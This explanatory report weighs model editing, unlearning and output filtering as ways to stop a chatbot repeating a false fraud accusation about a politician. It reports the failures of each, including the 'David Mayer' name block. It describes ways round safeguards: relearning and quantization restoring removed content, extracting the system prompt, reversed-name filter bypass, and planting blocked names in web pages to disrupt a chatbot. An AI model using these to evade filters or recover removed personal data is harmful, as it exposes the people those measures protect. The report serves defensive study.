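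Most of the difference came from how researchers tested the edits. Earlier tests fed the model the correct answer one token at a time, so an early mistake could not affect what followed. Suppose the right answer is "no criminal record" and the edited model starts with "a". The test would mark that word wrong, replace it with "no", and check whether the model continues with "criminal". In real use, the model would continue from "a", and the user would see the result.

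The tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. On a sample of questions with Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95.4 per cent with the cut-off and 47.8 per cent when the model could finish its answer, because edited models often went on to repeat themselves or add something false. For example, if the right answer was "no criminal record", a chatbot that answered "no criminal record before her fraud conviction" would have passed the test with the cut-off.

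Yang and colleagues found similar drops on the two older benchmarks, so their new questions were not the main cause. Their results don't cover AlphaEdit, and none of their models had more than 8 billion weights. But the results do undermine the near-perfect scores in earlier papers, including scores based only on whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one.

### What successive edits do to a model

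A company that corrects facts as complaints arrive will edit the same model repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the fine-tuning method got 40.5 per cent of them right on average, while the other methods averaged 9.3 per cent. In a smaller test with MEMIT, the first 20 corrections weakened as the team added more batches.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also found that successive edits steadily damaged knowledge of similar subjects. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did. Yang and colleagues got MEMIT's best results by making all 1,000 edits in one batch, but even those scores were below 30 per cent. It may therefore be better to keep a copy of the original weights and apply the whole list of corrections to it whenever a new one arrives.

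AlphaEdit remains effective for more edits, but it also has a limit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only about 49 per cent of cases in each of the four models tested. GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent by 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether it had really recovered or the measurement was faulty.

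The damage extended beyond the edited facts. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling which requests it should refuse. A company that edited its chatbot to protect people from false statements could weaken its other safeguards.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, even at 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan think these models' internal design breaks assumptions behind the method. On the models where it worked, the probability scores were excellent, but the text the models generated after editing was often incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the edits or a bug in the published code caused the incoherence, so high probability scores alone are not enough.

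### Editing compared with unlearning

An engineer can also use editing to remove a fact, by making "I don't know" the new answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared five editing methods used this way with four unlearning methods. The table gives some of their results for making Llama 2 7B forget 40 facts it learned in pre-training. The scores measure how much of the right answer's wording the model still produced. WISE is an editing method that stores changes in a separate set of weights, and DPO trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

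| Method | Facts to forget | Same facts, reworded questions | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last. Gradient ascent ruined the model. AlphaEdit removed most of the material and held up best under rewording among the methods that left the model usable. Unlike gradient difference, it doesn't require retained data. AlphaEdit did much worse with facts learned in fine-tuning. It again removed nearly everything it should have, but it scored only 0.25 on the facts to keep, against 0.80 for gradient difference. Lind's 30 documents were part of pre-training, where editing has the advantage.

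ROME and MEMIT initially ruined the model too. Li and colleagues largely solved this by merging five questions into one edit with a single refusal as the answer. This works because "I don't know" can answer any number of questions. Corrections for five different people can't be merged this way because each needs its own answer.

A refusal might satisfy someone who wants her medical history removed, but for Lind, "I don't know whether she has a criminal record" is a poor substitute for the truth, and voters may find it suspicious. AlphaEdit also sometimes produced stray words instead of a readable refusal, until Li and colleagues had the model write a suitable refusal for each question in advance.

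Low scores don't prove that the old fact is gone, either. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, an edit is evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association. Xu and colleagues say their warning about changing too few layers also applies to AlphaEdit.

### Editing the statement about Marta Lind

Editing suits the thirty-document version best, because the model has learned a fairly stable link between Lind and fraud. The engineer can replace it with a true statement, add an edit for the reverse direction, and check the model's answers to questions about prison, the finance committee and the 2016 case. The documents' influence may remain in other layers. The edit could also affect what the model says about other people called Marta Lind, because ROME computes the key from the name. For example, the model might say that a novelist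 with the same name sits on the council.

If no document accuses her, it is less clear what there is to edit. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between modifying a fact the model already produces and injecting one it does not. If the chatbot calls Lind a fraudster in most conversations and many wordings, it has a stable association that an engineer can try to modify. This could easily happen if the model has confused her with her predecessor. The engineer could then also edit in the name of the person the court convicted.

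If the accusation appears only occasionally, and with a different court each time, there may be no stored fact to replace. ROME's formula would still work, since it needs only a key for Lind and a new value, so the engineer could insert the fact that she has no criminal record. But Meng, Bau and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false. The edit might therefore stop the fraud claim, but the chatbot could still invent a bribery case about Lind.

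Putting new facts in the prompt can successfully change a model's answers, which suggests that in the web-page version, the retrieved page would often override an edit to the weights. The company would therefore still have to correct or exclude the page.

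## Testing whether removed content is gone

Marta Lind's company has to check whether its treatment worked. It can ask the chatbot about her again, many times, and look for the accusation. If the accusation appears, the treatment has failed. If it doesn't, the treatment may still have failed, because the accusation may be absent from those answers by chance, and because a model can contain a statement that it no longer produces.

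### How many questions to ask

Suppose the treated chatbot still calls Lind a fraudster in 0.5 per cent of its answers about her. Each answer then has a 99.5 per cent chance of being clean, and the chance that 100 test answers are all clean is

0.995^100 = 0.61

So a test of 100 questions misses the accusation 61 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs n questions, where

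n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 = 597.6

That means 598 questions. If users then ask the chatbot 10,000 questions about her, the accusation will appear about 50 times.

If a model gives 100 answers without repeating the removed claim, the true rate of repetition could still be almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean answers. A company that wanted to claim a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore need about 30,000 clean answers, and would have to use software to check them. A simple search for the word "fraud" would not be enough, because it would miss phrases such as "served time for embezzlement".

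All this assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people ask. Suppose users have 20 equally common ways of asking about Lind, and the accusation survives in only one of them, in 10 per cent of answers. The overall rate is again 0.5 per cent. Collecting 30 answers to each wording, 600 in all, would catch the accusation about 96 per cent of the time, but collecting all 600 from one of the other wordings would never catch it. The tester also has to leave the chatbot's random choice of words switched on, as it is for users, because without it the model tends to repeat its most probable answer.

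### Outputs and contents

Even a perfect measurement of the outputs would not settle what the weights contain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that separates the two. Suppose the blogger's post gave Lind a prison sentence of 14 months, and imagine a second world in which it said 18. If the treated weights would differ predictably between the two worlds, they still contain the figure. Formally, removal is complete only if

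I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the figure in the post, θ is the trained weights, and U(θ) is the weights after the removal procedure. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about Y. The definition works only for details that nobody could guess. It suits the length of a prison sentence better than the bare accusation, because a model might also infer the accusation from articles about Lind's predecessor.

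Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on texts in both languages until their outputs were almost identical, so it would have passed a test based on outputs. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so it must have kept a good deal of its Korean.

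This is a problem for methods that adjust existing weights, since most of them are designed to match the outputs of a retrained model. The outputs here matched almost perfectly, but the capability remained.

### Relearning from related facts

Researchers often test whether removed content is still present in a model by training the model a little further and checking whether the content returns. If the extra training includes the removed content, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the content again.

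Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts left out of retraining. They first apply an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different twentieth-century events. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Since the year of one event doesn't help the model predict the year of another, any improvement on the held-out facts must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

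They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Each run retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger treatment didn't help much. In one series of tests, RMU was strengthened until the model's accuracy on the material it should have kept fell to 25 per cent, and the removed facts still came back.

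Results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Recovery of invented birthdays stayed high after RMU but was below 35 per cent after the other two methods. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that TOFU and similar tests, which use fine-tuned facts, may make removal look more durable than it would be for Lind's 30 documents.

Deeb and Roger checked that the test detects hidden facts by hiding some on purpose. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on a portion of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. The test could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model, so a low recovery rate suggests but does not prove that the content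 is gone.

The test is also impractical for Lind because it needs hundreds of independent facts and her case involves only one accusation. A company that had removed statements about 500 people could run the test on the whole group, using a private copy of the model. It would learn whether its method tends to remove statements or only hide them, but not which of the two had happened for any one person.

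### Newer methods under the same test

Research from 2026 still finds most methods inadequate. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that existing methods are about as robust as ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The original model answered 57.6 per cent correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7 per cent, but retraining on related facts raised it to 54.6 per cent.

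Their explanation concerns the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Unlearning methods mostly push along these directions, since that is where the slopes are steepest. But retraining on almost any related text pushes back along the same ones. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of a change that retraining undoes:

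share undone ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose retraining has gone on long enough to undo 95 per cent of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would have undone only about 3 per cent.

So they remove the dominant directions from the calculation and make the method work on the minor ones. Adding this to RMU alone barely helped, as retraining still brought accuracy back to 53.9 per cent. It worked much better when combined with a different removal method and an earlier technique that strips the dominant directions out of each training step. Together they lowered accuracy to 25.9 per cent, about what guessing would give, and retraining raised it only to 31.6 per cent. The model lost little general knowledge. The earlier technique accounts for much of the improvement, since accuracy after retraining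 was 37.2 per cent without the new addition.

This is progress, and it makes the 88 per cent figure seem less inevitable, but the result covers only one kind of recovery attempt on a model with 8 billion weights.

### Return after compression

Removed content can also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. Companies often compress a model before putting it into service by rounding its weights, which is called quantization. A weight normally takes up 16 or 32 bits. With 4 bits, only 16 different values are available for a whole block of weights, and each weight moves to the nearest one. The gap between neighbouring values is

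gap = largest weight in the block ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200, an unrealistic number that keeps the sums simple. The gap between the values a weight can take is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 8, 4-bit rounding would send both values to 0 and erase the change, while 8-bit rounding would keep them apart.

Compressing a model can restore content that unlearning seemed to remove, because engineers keep unlearning's changes small to protect the rest of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that the MUSE benchmark uses a step size about a thirtieth of the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. They tested six versions of gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. With the versions that protect retained material, the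 models kept on average 21 per cent of what they should have forgotten before compression and 83 per cent after 4-bit compression. 8-bit compression made little difference.

A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 on a 100-point measure of word-for-word recall before 4-bit compression and 13.6 after it. One of the gradient ascent versions scored slightly better before compression, at 13.0, but rose to 75.6 afterward. Before compression, then, the measure did not distinguish a model that had never trained on the books from one that still retained their text.

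Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy that takes larger training steps but changes only the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. With NPO, it cut word-for-word recall after compression from 66.0 to zero. However, it also lowered the score on the material to keep, and with one version of gradient ascent, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. They describe the remedy as very sensitive to its settings.

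For Lind's company there is a simple lesson, which is to test the version that users will get. A company that tests the full model and then serves a 4-bit copy has tested the wrong one. (Anyone can compress a model whose weights are public, a problem for a later section.)

### What the benchmarks miss

Most research papers don't include tests like these. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent relied on one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about the retained material. But a real question can concern both, such as "Who chaired the finance committee before Marta Lind, and what did the court convict him of?"

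One test joined two questions from the TOFU benchmark, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to refuse declined both. ECO, another method, uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and garbles them before they reach the model. Its classifier labelled the pair as permitted, and the model answered both questions correctly, including the one about the forgotten author.

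In a second experiment, Thaker, Hu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on subjects that a model treated with RMU should still have been able to handle. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts that RMU had targeted. The treated model's accuracy fell by 28 per cent, to little better than guessing, while the untreated model's generally rose slightly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes the same kind of failure, in which forgotten words become triggers that spoil answers to harmless questions. Lind's name could become such a trigger, so that the model gets questions about the council's budget wrong whenever they mention her.

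A method can easily score well by exploiting features of the test. A filter that searches for the names of the authors to be forgotten and substitutes a refusal gets almost perfect accuracy on TOFU, because nearly every question or answer contains the full name. The first published version of ECO did well on a test of hazardous knowledge because its classifier relied on a standard phrase before each question, which named a "college" subject only when the question was harmless. Without the phrase, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

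In fairness, most of the benchmarks' creators had given their own warnings, so the researchers who ignored them share the blame. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in any test, though this is a weaker explanation here because swapping in the new option did not hurt the untreated model's performance. As Thaker, Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the name filter also fails to meet TOFU's own standard, which is that a model should behave like a retrained one. The filter always refuses questions that a retrained model would answer with a guess.

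The more useful response has been to build harder tests. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark that focuses on the overlap between forgotten and retained material. *K-Bench* (2026) tests thirteen methods in models that act as agents, and criticizes methods that change the weights for treating answers to a set of test questions as sufficient evidence of what a model still knows. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* proposes a stricter rule for declaring success. The company must set limits in advance for the content's remaining influence, the model's usefulness, and changes to unrelated answers. It must then meet those limits on every route by which the content could appear and in every kind of test it has promised, both on the first day and later. If it skips a test, the claim that depends on that test counts as unsupported.

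### What a regulator can verify

Suppose a data protection authority doesn't trust the company's tests and asks for the weights. The weights alone don't show which data produced them, as Bourtoule and colleagues pointed out. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) extend this point in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. If training without the 30 documents could also have produced the current weights, a definition of unlearning based only on the weights would let the company claim it had removed the documents without doing anything.

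The authority might therefore ask for the training log, a record of the batches of text and the weights after each step. It could repeat any step and compare the results. But a training step uses only the average slope over a batch, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. So a dishonest company could go through its genuine log, find each batch that contained one of the documents, and substitute a batch that did not. The forged step passes inspection if

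distance(recorded next weights, next weights recomputed from the substitute batch) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance that the authority has to allow because different computers round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated such forgeries on standard models and datasets. They conclude that a company can only ever prove that it followed a particular procedure, and that someone outside has to be able to check this.

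Forging a log may be harder in practice than this suggests. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), existing methods can't match the original steps closely enough, so a careful inspector would easily notice the forgery. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with a proof that suitable substitutes are rare, although the proof covers only forgeries of a single step. The strong claim that no log could ever convince anyone now looks doubtful, but the weaker claim that the weights alone prove nothing has held up.

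Other researchers want to make the procedure itself checkable. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that would let the company show that it carried out the removal correctly without revealing its data or weights. The design includes defences against the known forgeries. Such proofs usually take far more computation than the work they certify, which is a serious obstacle for a large language model. Nobody can generally audit a comparison with a hypothetical retrained model, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces that comparison with a statistical condition on the outputs that an auditor could test. Graßhoff and colleagues find that there is currently no standard way to verify approximate unlearning.

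The authority can question the chatbot, but the answers don't settle whether the documents' influence is gone. The accusation may have stopped only because the company suppressed it. It may also continue after the company has honestly removed the documents, because even a retrained model could produce it, as in the earlier example, where it still appeared in 35 of every 100 conversations. An authority that cares about both Lind's data and her reputation needs evidence about the procedure and, separately, a large enough sample of answers.

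### Comparing the model before and after

Removal can reveal the removed content to anyone who can compare the model before and after the treatment. If the probability of "fraudster" after Lind's name drops sharply while other probabilities stay much the same, that person can easily work out what she complained about.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, measured how much removed text an attacker could recover after exact unlearning, which most researchers had assumed to be safe. They fine-tuned two models on a set of texts, then went back to the starting models and fine-tuned them again without a tenth of the texts. Their attacker had the first half of each removed text and could read the word probabilities of both the old model and the new one. With Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and MUSE's texts, the attacker could complete 0.4 per cent of the removed texts exactly using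 the new model alone, 10.1 per cent using the old model alone, and 22.4 per cent using both. With Llama 2 7B, which had memorised more to begin with, the gain was smaller, from 38.4 to 43.8 per cent.

The removed texts were therefore more exposed after the removal than before it, at least to someone who had kept the old model. However, the experiment made the attack fairly easy, because the attacker already knew half of each text and the two models differed in little except the removed tenth. If a company retrained a large model from scratch, the difference concerning Lind would be mixed in with thousands of accidental ones. A small edit made only in response to her complaint would be much easier to detect. Companies therefore have a reason to handle complaints in batches, together with other updates, and to avoid showing users exact probabilities.

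### Training a fresh model on the treated one

In the second part of the Korean experiment, Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. When they later trained the new model on Korean, it learned the language about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it, so this kind of imitation may be a way to make removal last.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It seems to help here because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so a capability that doesn't appear in them stays behind in the teacher's weights. The researchers then replaced the ideal English-only teacher, which no company would have, with models treated with gradient difference, RMU or a third method. Students of these models relearned the removed material much more slowly than their teachers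 did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

Full distillation means training a whole new model, so the team looked for something cheaper. They take the treated model and damage its weights:

damaged weights = (1 − a) × treated weights + a × b × random noise

Here, a sets how much of the old model to destroy, and b sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the treated one until it works properly again. More damage makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

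That is a modest saving. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, and if the proportion held for a model of that size, the bill would still be roughly $290 million to $390 million. But many developers already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could treat the large model first at little extra cost. Another advantage over retraining is that the team had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data as unwanted. Lind's company might not have to find every repost, because the student learns to imitate the treated model's predictions about a text instead of the text itself.

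The evidence comes from small models. Those in the language experiments had 100 million weights, and the targets were broad abilities such as Korean or multiplication. When the method was used to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, it again slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores dropped by an average of 4.88 per cent, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it did too little repair training, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a single statement about one person.

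How well the first treatment worked also limits the result. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU separated what to forget from what to keep less well than the other methods did, and its student was less resistant to relearning. A student imitates whatever its teacher still produces. If the treated chatbot calls Lind a fraudster in 0.5 per cent of its answers, the new model may well learn to do the same, and the company would again need about 600 questions to detect it.

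## Blocking the statement without changing the model

If Marta Lind's company can't remove the accusation from the model's weights, it can still keep most users from reading it by changing the software around the model, which is much faster than changing the model itself.

### Where each measure acts

The earliest place to act is the user's question. Software can compare it with a list of names and stop if it finds "Marta Lind". This works only when the user types the name, but chatbots also mention people nobody asked about. A clickbait article on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in Harry Potter films quoted the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns, who didn't recall saying the words, and placed him at Cambridge. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) assumes that a language model made up the quotation. Whoever requested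 the article probably never typed Binns's name, so a filter on questions would not have helped him.

The company can also add to the system prompt, the instructions that it places ahead of every conversation. *Cortex* (2026) includes an example prompt for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt lists ten famous people as restricted, with aliases such as "Oracle of Omaha" for the investor Warren Buffett, and instructs the model to reply "I don't have information about that person." A model can recognise a listed person from a description that isn't on the list, which simple name matching can't do. But models don't always follow instructions. Binns and Edwards expect such a list to help somewhat, but not to be foolproof, and to interfere with useful answers. A list of thousands of names would also lengthen every prompt, and a user who got the model to repeat its instructions would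 see them all.

The finished answer is the last place to block the statement. A name list works here even if the question didn't contain the name. A classifier, a second model that classifies the answer as acceptable or not, can in principle tell an accusation from a passing mention. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes filters that compare each new answer with a stored collection of unwanted ones. If such a filter compares meaning rather than exact wording, storing the accusation against Lind could also let it catch "served time for embezzlement".

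Defamation is especially hard for classifiers to detect. They can recognise a racist insult from its wording, but "She was convicted of fraud in 2016" reads the same whether it is true or false. The classifier therefore needs the facts, either from a complaint the company has already examined or from a source it can consult.

### The "David Mayer" block

Over the weekend of 30 November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It broke off with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Not Just 'David Mayer'* that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, triggered the same error.

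Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six names and discusses the likely reasons they were blocked. Brian Hood, a whistleblower whom ChatGPT had described as a criminal, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, and about a month later ChatGPT was failing on his name. Turley had complained that year that ChatGPT reported a sexual harassment claim against him that nobody had made. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European law to have his data deleted. Zittrain had made no known complaint, and nobody could explain why David Faber's name was blocked. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

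The errors suggest that a program was checking ChatGPT's answers for exact names. Zittrain found that the chatbot also failed when his name was the answer to a question, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered the error too, presumably because the model then wrote "David Mayer". But the news site ZME Science reported that users could get answers about the British heir David Mayer de Rothschild by calling him "David de Rothschild".

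The block applied only to OpenAI's consumer apps. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that it did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. Another company's chatbot built on the same model could still have repeated the false story about Hood.

OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, ZME Science reported. By Tuesday ChatGPT could write the name again, but the other five names still caused errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI did not explain those errors. When asked, ChatGPT suggested privacy concerns and incomplete data, but its answer is weak evidence because a model has no special access to the reasons for a filter around it.

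There seems to be no public record of whether OpenAI later lifted the other five blocks. The practice predates 2024. Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data in 2023 because ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. According to Binns and Edwards, Hanff says OpenAI responded by filtering his name. He considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete the models. When another European complainant asked for a correction, OpenAI again proposed blocking, according to Jobs & Hire's *ChatGPT Faces Another EU Privacy Complaint After Failing to Correct Misinformation* (2024).

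### Too much and too little

A list of blocked names can't distinguish between people who share a name. After OpenAI lifted the block, the magazine Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT answered a question about David Mayer by saying that the name was relatively common and asking for more context. One David Mayer was an American theatre historian in Britain who had been confused with a Chechen member of Islamic State on terrorist watch lists. Techdirt thought the block might have concerned him. If so, OpenAI's attempt to protect him also stopped ChatGPT from naming anyone else called David Mayer.

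Blocking a name also blocks true statements that include it. When ChatGPT was blocked from writing "Brian Hood", it could not tell users that Hood had exposed the bribery. A voter who asked how Marta Lind had voted on the budget would get an error message but could still see the records of Lind's opponents.

The accusation can also get past the list. A question about "the chair of the finance committee" may produce an answer that never names her. In Polish, her first name changes to "Marty" in some grammatical cases, and Russian text would spell her whole name in Cyrillic. The company can add variants, but broader entries block more unrelated people. "Lind" alone would also block answers that name the nineteenth-century singer Jenny Lind. Binns and Edwards point out that engineers can't test every input to a chatbot, as they could with a simple database, because the possible questions are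 unlimited.

Users can also work out who is on the list. Within days, they had found six names and proposed a reason for most of them, which led readers back to the accusations that Hood and Turley had objected to. The Independent mentions users who feared the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. People also suspected Zittrain and de Rothschild of demanding blocks, though neither had asked for one. A bland refusal would reveal less than an error message, but anyone could still find blocked names by comparing the app's answers with those from the unfiltered API.

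Blocks can also help attackers. The technology site Ars Technica, as reported by Entrepreneur, suggested that ChatGPT's failure on certain names gave attackers a new way to interfere with it. For example, someone could put a blocked name on a web page so that the chatbot stops partway through summarising the page.

A filter also cannot control what people do with an answer they have received, and Bogen and colleagues consider this limit inherent in the method. An accurate account of the 2016 fraud case could still help a user write a smear against Lind by hand.

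### Checking every answer

A classifier that judges claims could avoid much of the damage done by name lists. Suppose a company runs one on every answer about a named person. Of a million such answers, 1,000 contain a damaging falsehood. The classifier catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

correct flags = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

wrong flags = 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

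share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ 20,880 = 4.3 per cent

The company would block about 22 acceptable answers for every falsehood it stopped, and 100 falsehoods would still get through. Because there are 999 acceptable answers for every false one, even a classifier with a low error rate produces many wrong flags. For half its flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of acceptable answers.

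A slower second check on the flagged answers would reduce the number of acceptable answers blocked. If it also caught 90 per cent of the falsehoods that reached it, and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the acceptable answers, the company would block 810 falsehoods and 999 acceptable answers. About 45 per cent of the blocks would then be right, but 190 falsehoods would get through instead of 100. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic if both use the same sources.

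The effect of wrongly flagging an acceptable answer depends on what the software does next. If it blocks every flagged answer, it will block about 2 per cent of acceptable ones. If it runs a search and has the model try again, most users would notice only a delay.

A classifier's flags can be much more reliable after a complaint, when it can be applied only to answers about the person who complained. In the invented example used earlier, the chatbot calls Lind a fraudster in 60 of 100 conversations. A classifier with the same error rates would catch 54 of the 60 accusations and wrongly flag about one of the other 40 answers. Nearly all its flags would be right, but six accusations would still reach users. If unlearning had already cut the rate of accusations to 0.5 per cent, only about 18 per cent of the flags would be right, but far fewer accusations would reach users.

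A narrow check works best where the model often generates the same falsehood. It doesn't help people who don't know what other users read about them in the chatbot's answers.

### Correcting what the system retrieves

In the web-page version of Lind's case, the company can exclude the page with the accusation and also supply a better source, so that voters get an answer instead of an error message. Whenever a question concerns Lind, software could add a short, verified note to the model's input: Lind became chair of the finance committee in 2019, and the 2016 conviction was her predecessor's.

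Some evidence supports this approach even when the falsehood comes from the weights. Cohen and colleagues found that putting a new fact in the prompt changed related answers more reliably than editing the model with ROME. But somebody has to check the note, keep it up to date and make sure the software doesn't attach it to a different person named Marta Lind. The model may also misread the note. Binns and Edwards cite a test in which legal research services produced false statements fairly often even though they worked from retrieved documents.

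### What the companies offer

OpenAI now has a formal procedure, described in its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The applicant sends proof of identity, links to the relevant chats and detailed reasons. OpenAI then weighs factors including the person's public role, the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information, and the public interest in it.

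Lind would have difficulty with parts of this process. Her public role may count against her, although a false claim that she was convicted doesn't help voters. OpenAI can't independently investigate disputed facts, and it gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. Because the crime never took place, she has no court decision to cite and would need other evidence, perhaps an official certificate that she has no criminal record. She would also need to link to a chat containing the accusation, and if it appears in only 0.5 per cent of answers, she might have to ask hundreds of times to get one.

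A successful request would not remove the accusation from websites or search engines, which she would have to contact separately. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (24 August 2026 version) also lets people request a correction instead of removal. OpenAI considers these requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people can ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers where privacy law provides for it. They can use a form or choose "Report legal issue" below the answer. Because Gemini bases some answers on Google Search results, correcting an answer may also require changing those results.

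Anthropic asks for screenshots, the prompt used or the addresses of any web pages cited, and warns that it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data. In its privacy policy, as recorded by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic commits to "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in answers, but says this may not always be possible because the models are technically complex.

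### The case for blocking

Despite these faults, blocking has advantages over any change to the weights. It takes effect at once, whereas Lind might wait months for a retrained model. Comparing an answer with a list takes almost no computation. A mistaken block is also easy to undo, as OpenAI showed when it restored "David Mayer" within days.

Blocking is also the only one of these remedies that works the same way whether the model memorised the statement or fabricated it, so the company doesn't have to find out which it did before acting.

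Techdirt concedes that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but considers it neither sustainable nor sensible. That criticism is convincing for blocks on whole names, but less so for a filter that stops a false claim about a politician without blocking her voting record. Graßhoff and colleagues, drawing on guidance from the French data protection regulator, see little role for filters in legal erasure except as an emergency measure.

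Lind's case might well be urgent, for instance if the accusation appeared three weeks before an election. The company could then block the claim that day, add the verified note, and work on the weights afterwards. The block would protect her only where the company controls the software, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave the filter out.

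## Models whose weights have been released

Some developers, including Google and Meta, publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and modify it. If Marta Lind's chatbot runs on one, the company's measures may protect only the people who use its own website.

### What changes with a download

The filter, the system prompt and the verified note about Lind are on the company's servers, separate from the weights. A download of the weights includes none of them, so anyone who runs the downloaded model gets its unfiltered answers.

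If the company corrects the weights and publishes new files, the old files stay on every computer that already has them, and the computers' owners may prefer to keep them. Willison (2024) counts protection from updates among the main benefits of running a model oneself, because a new version can break prompts that worked well with the old one.

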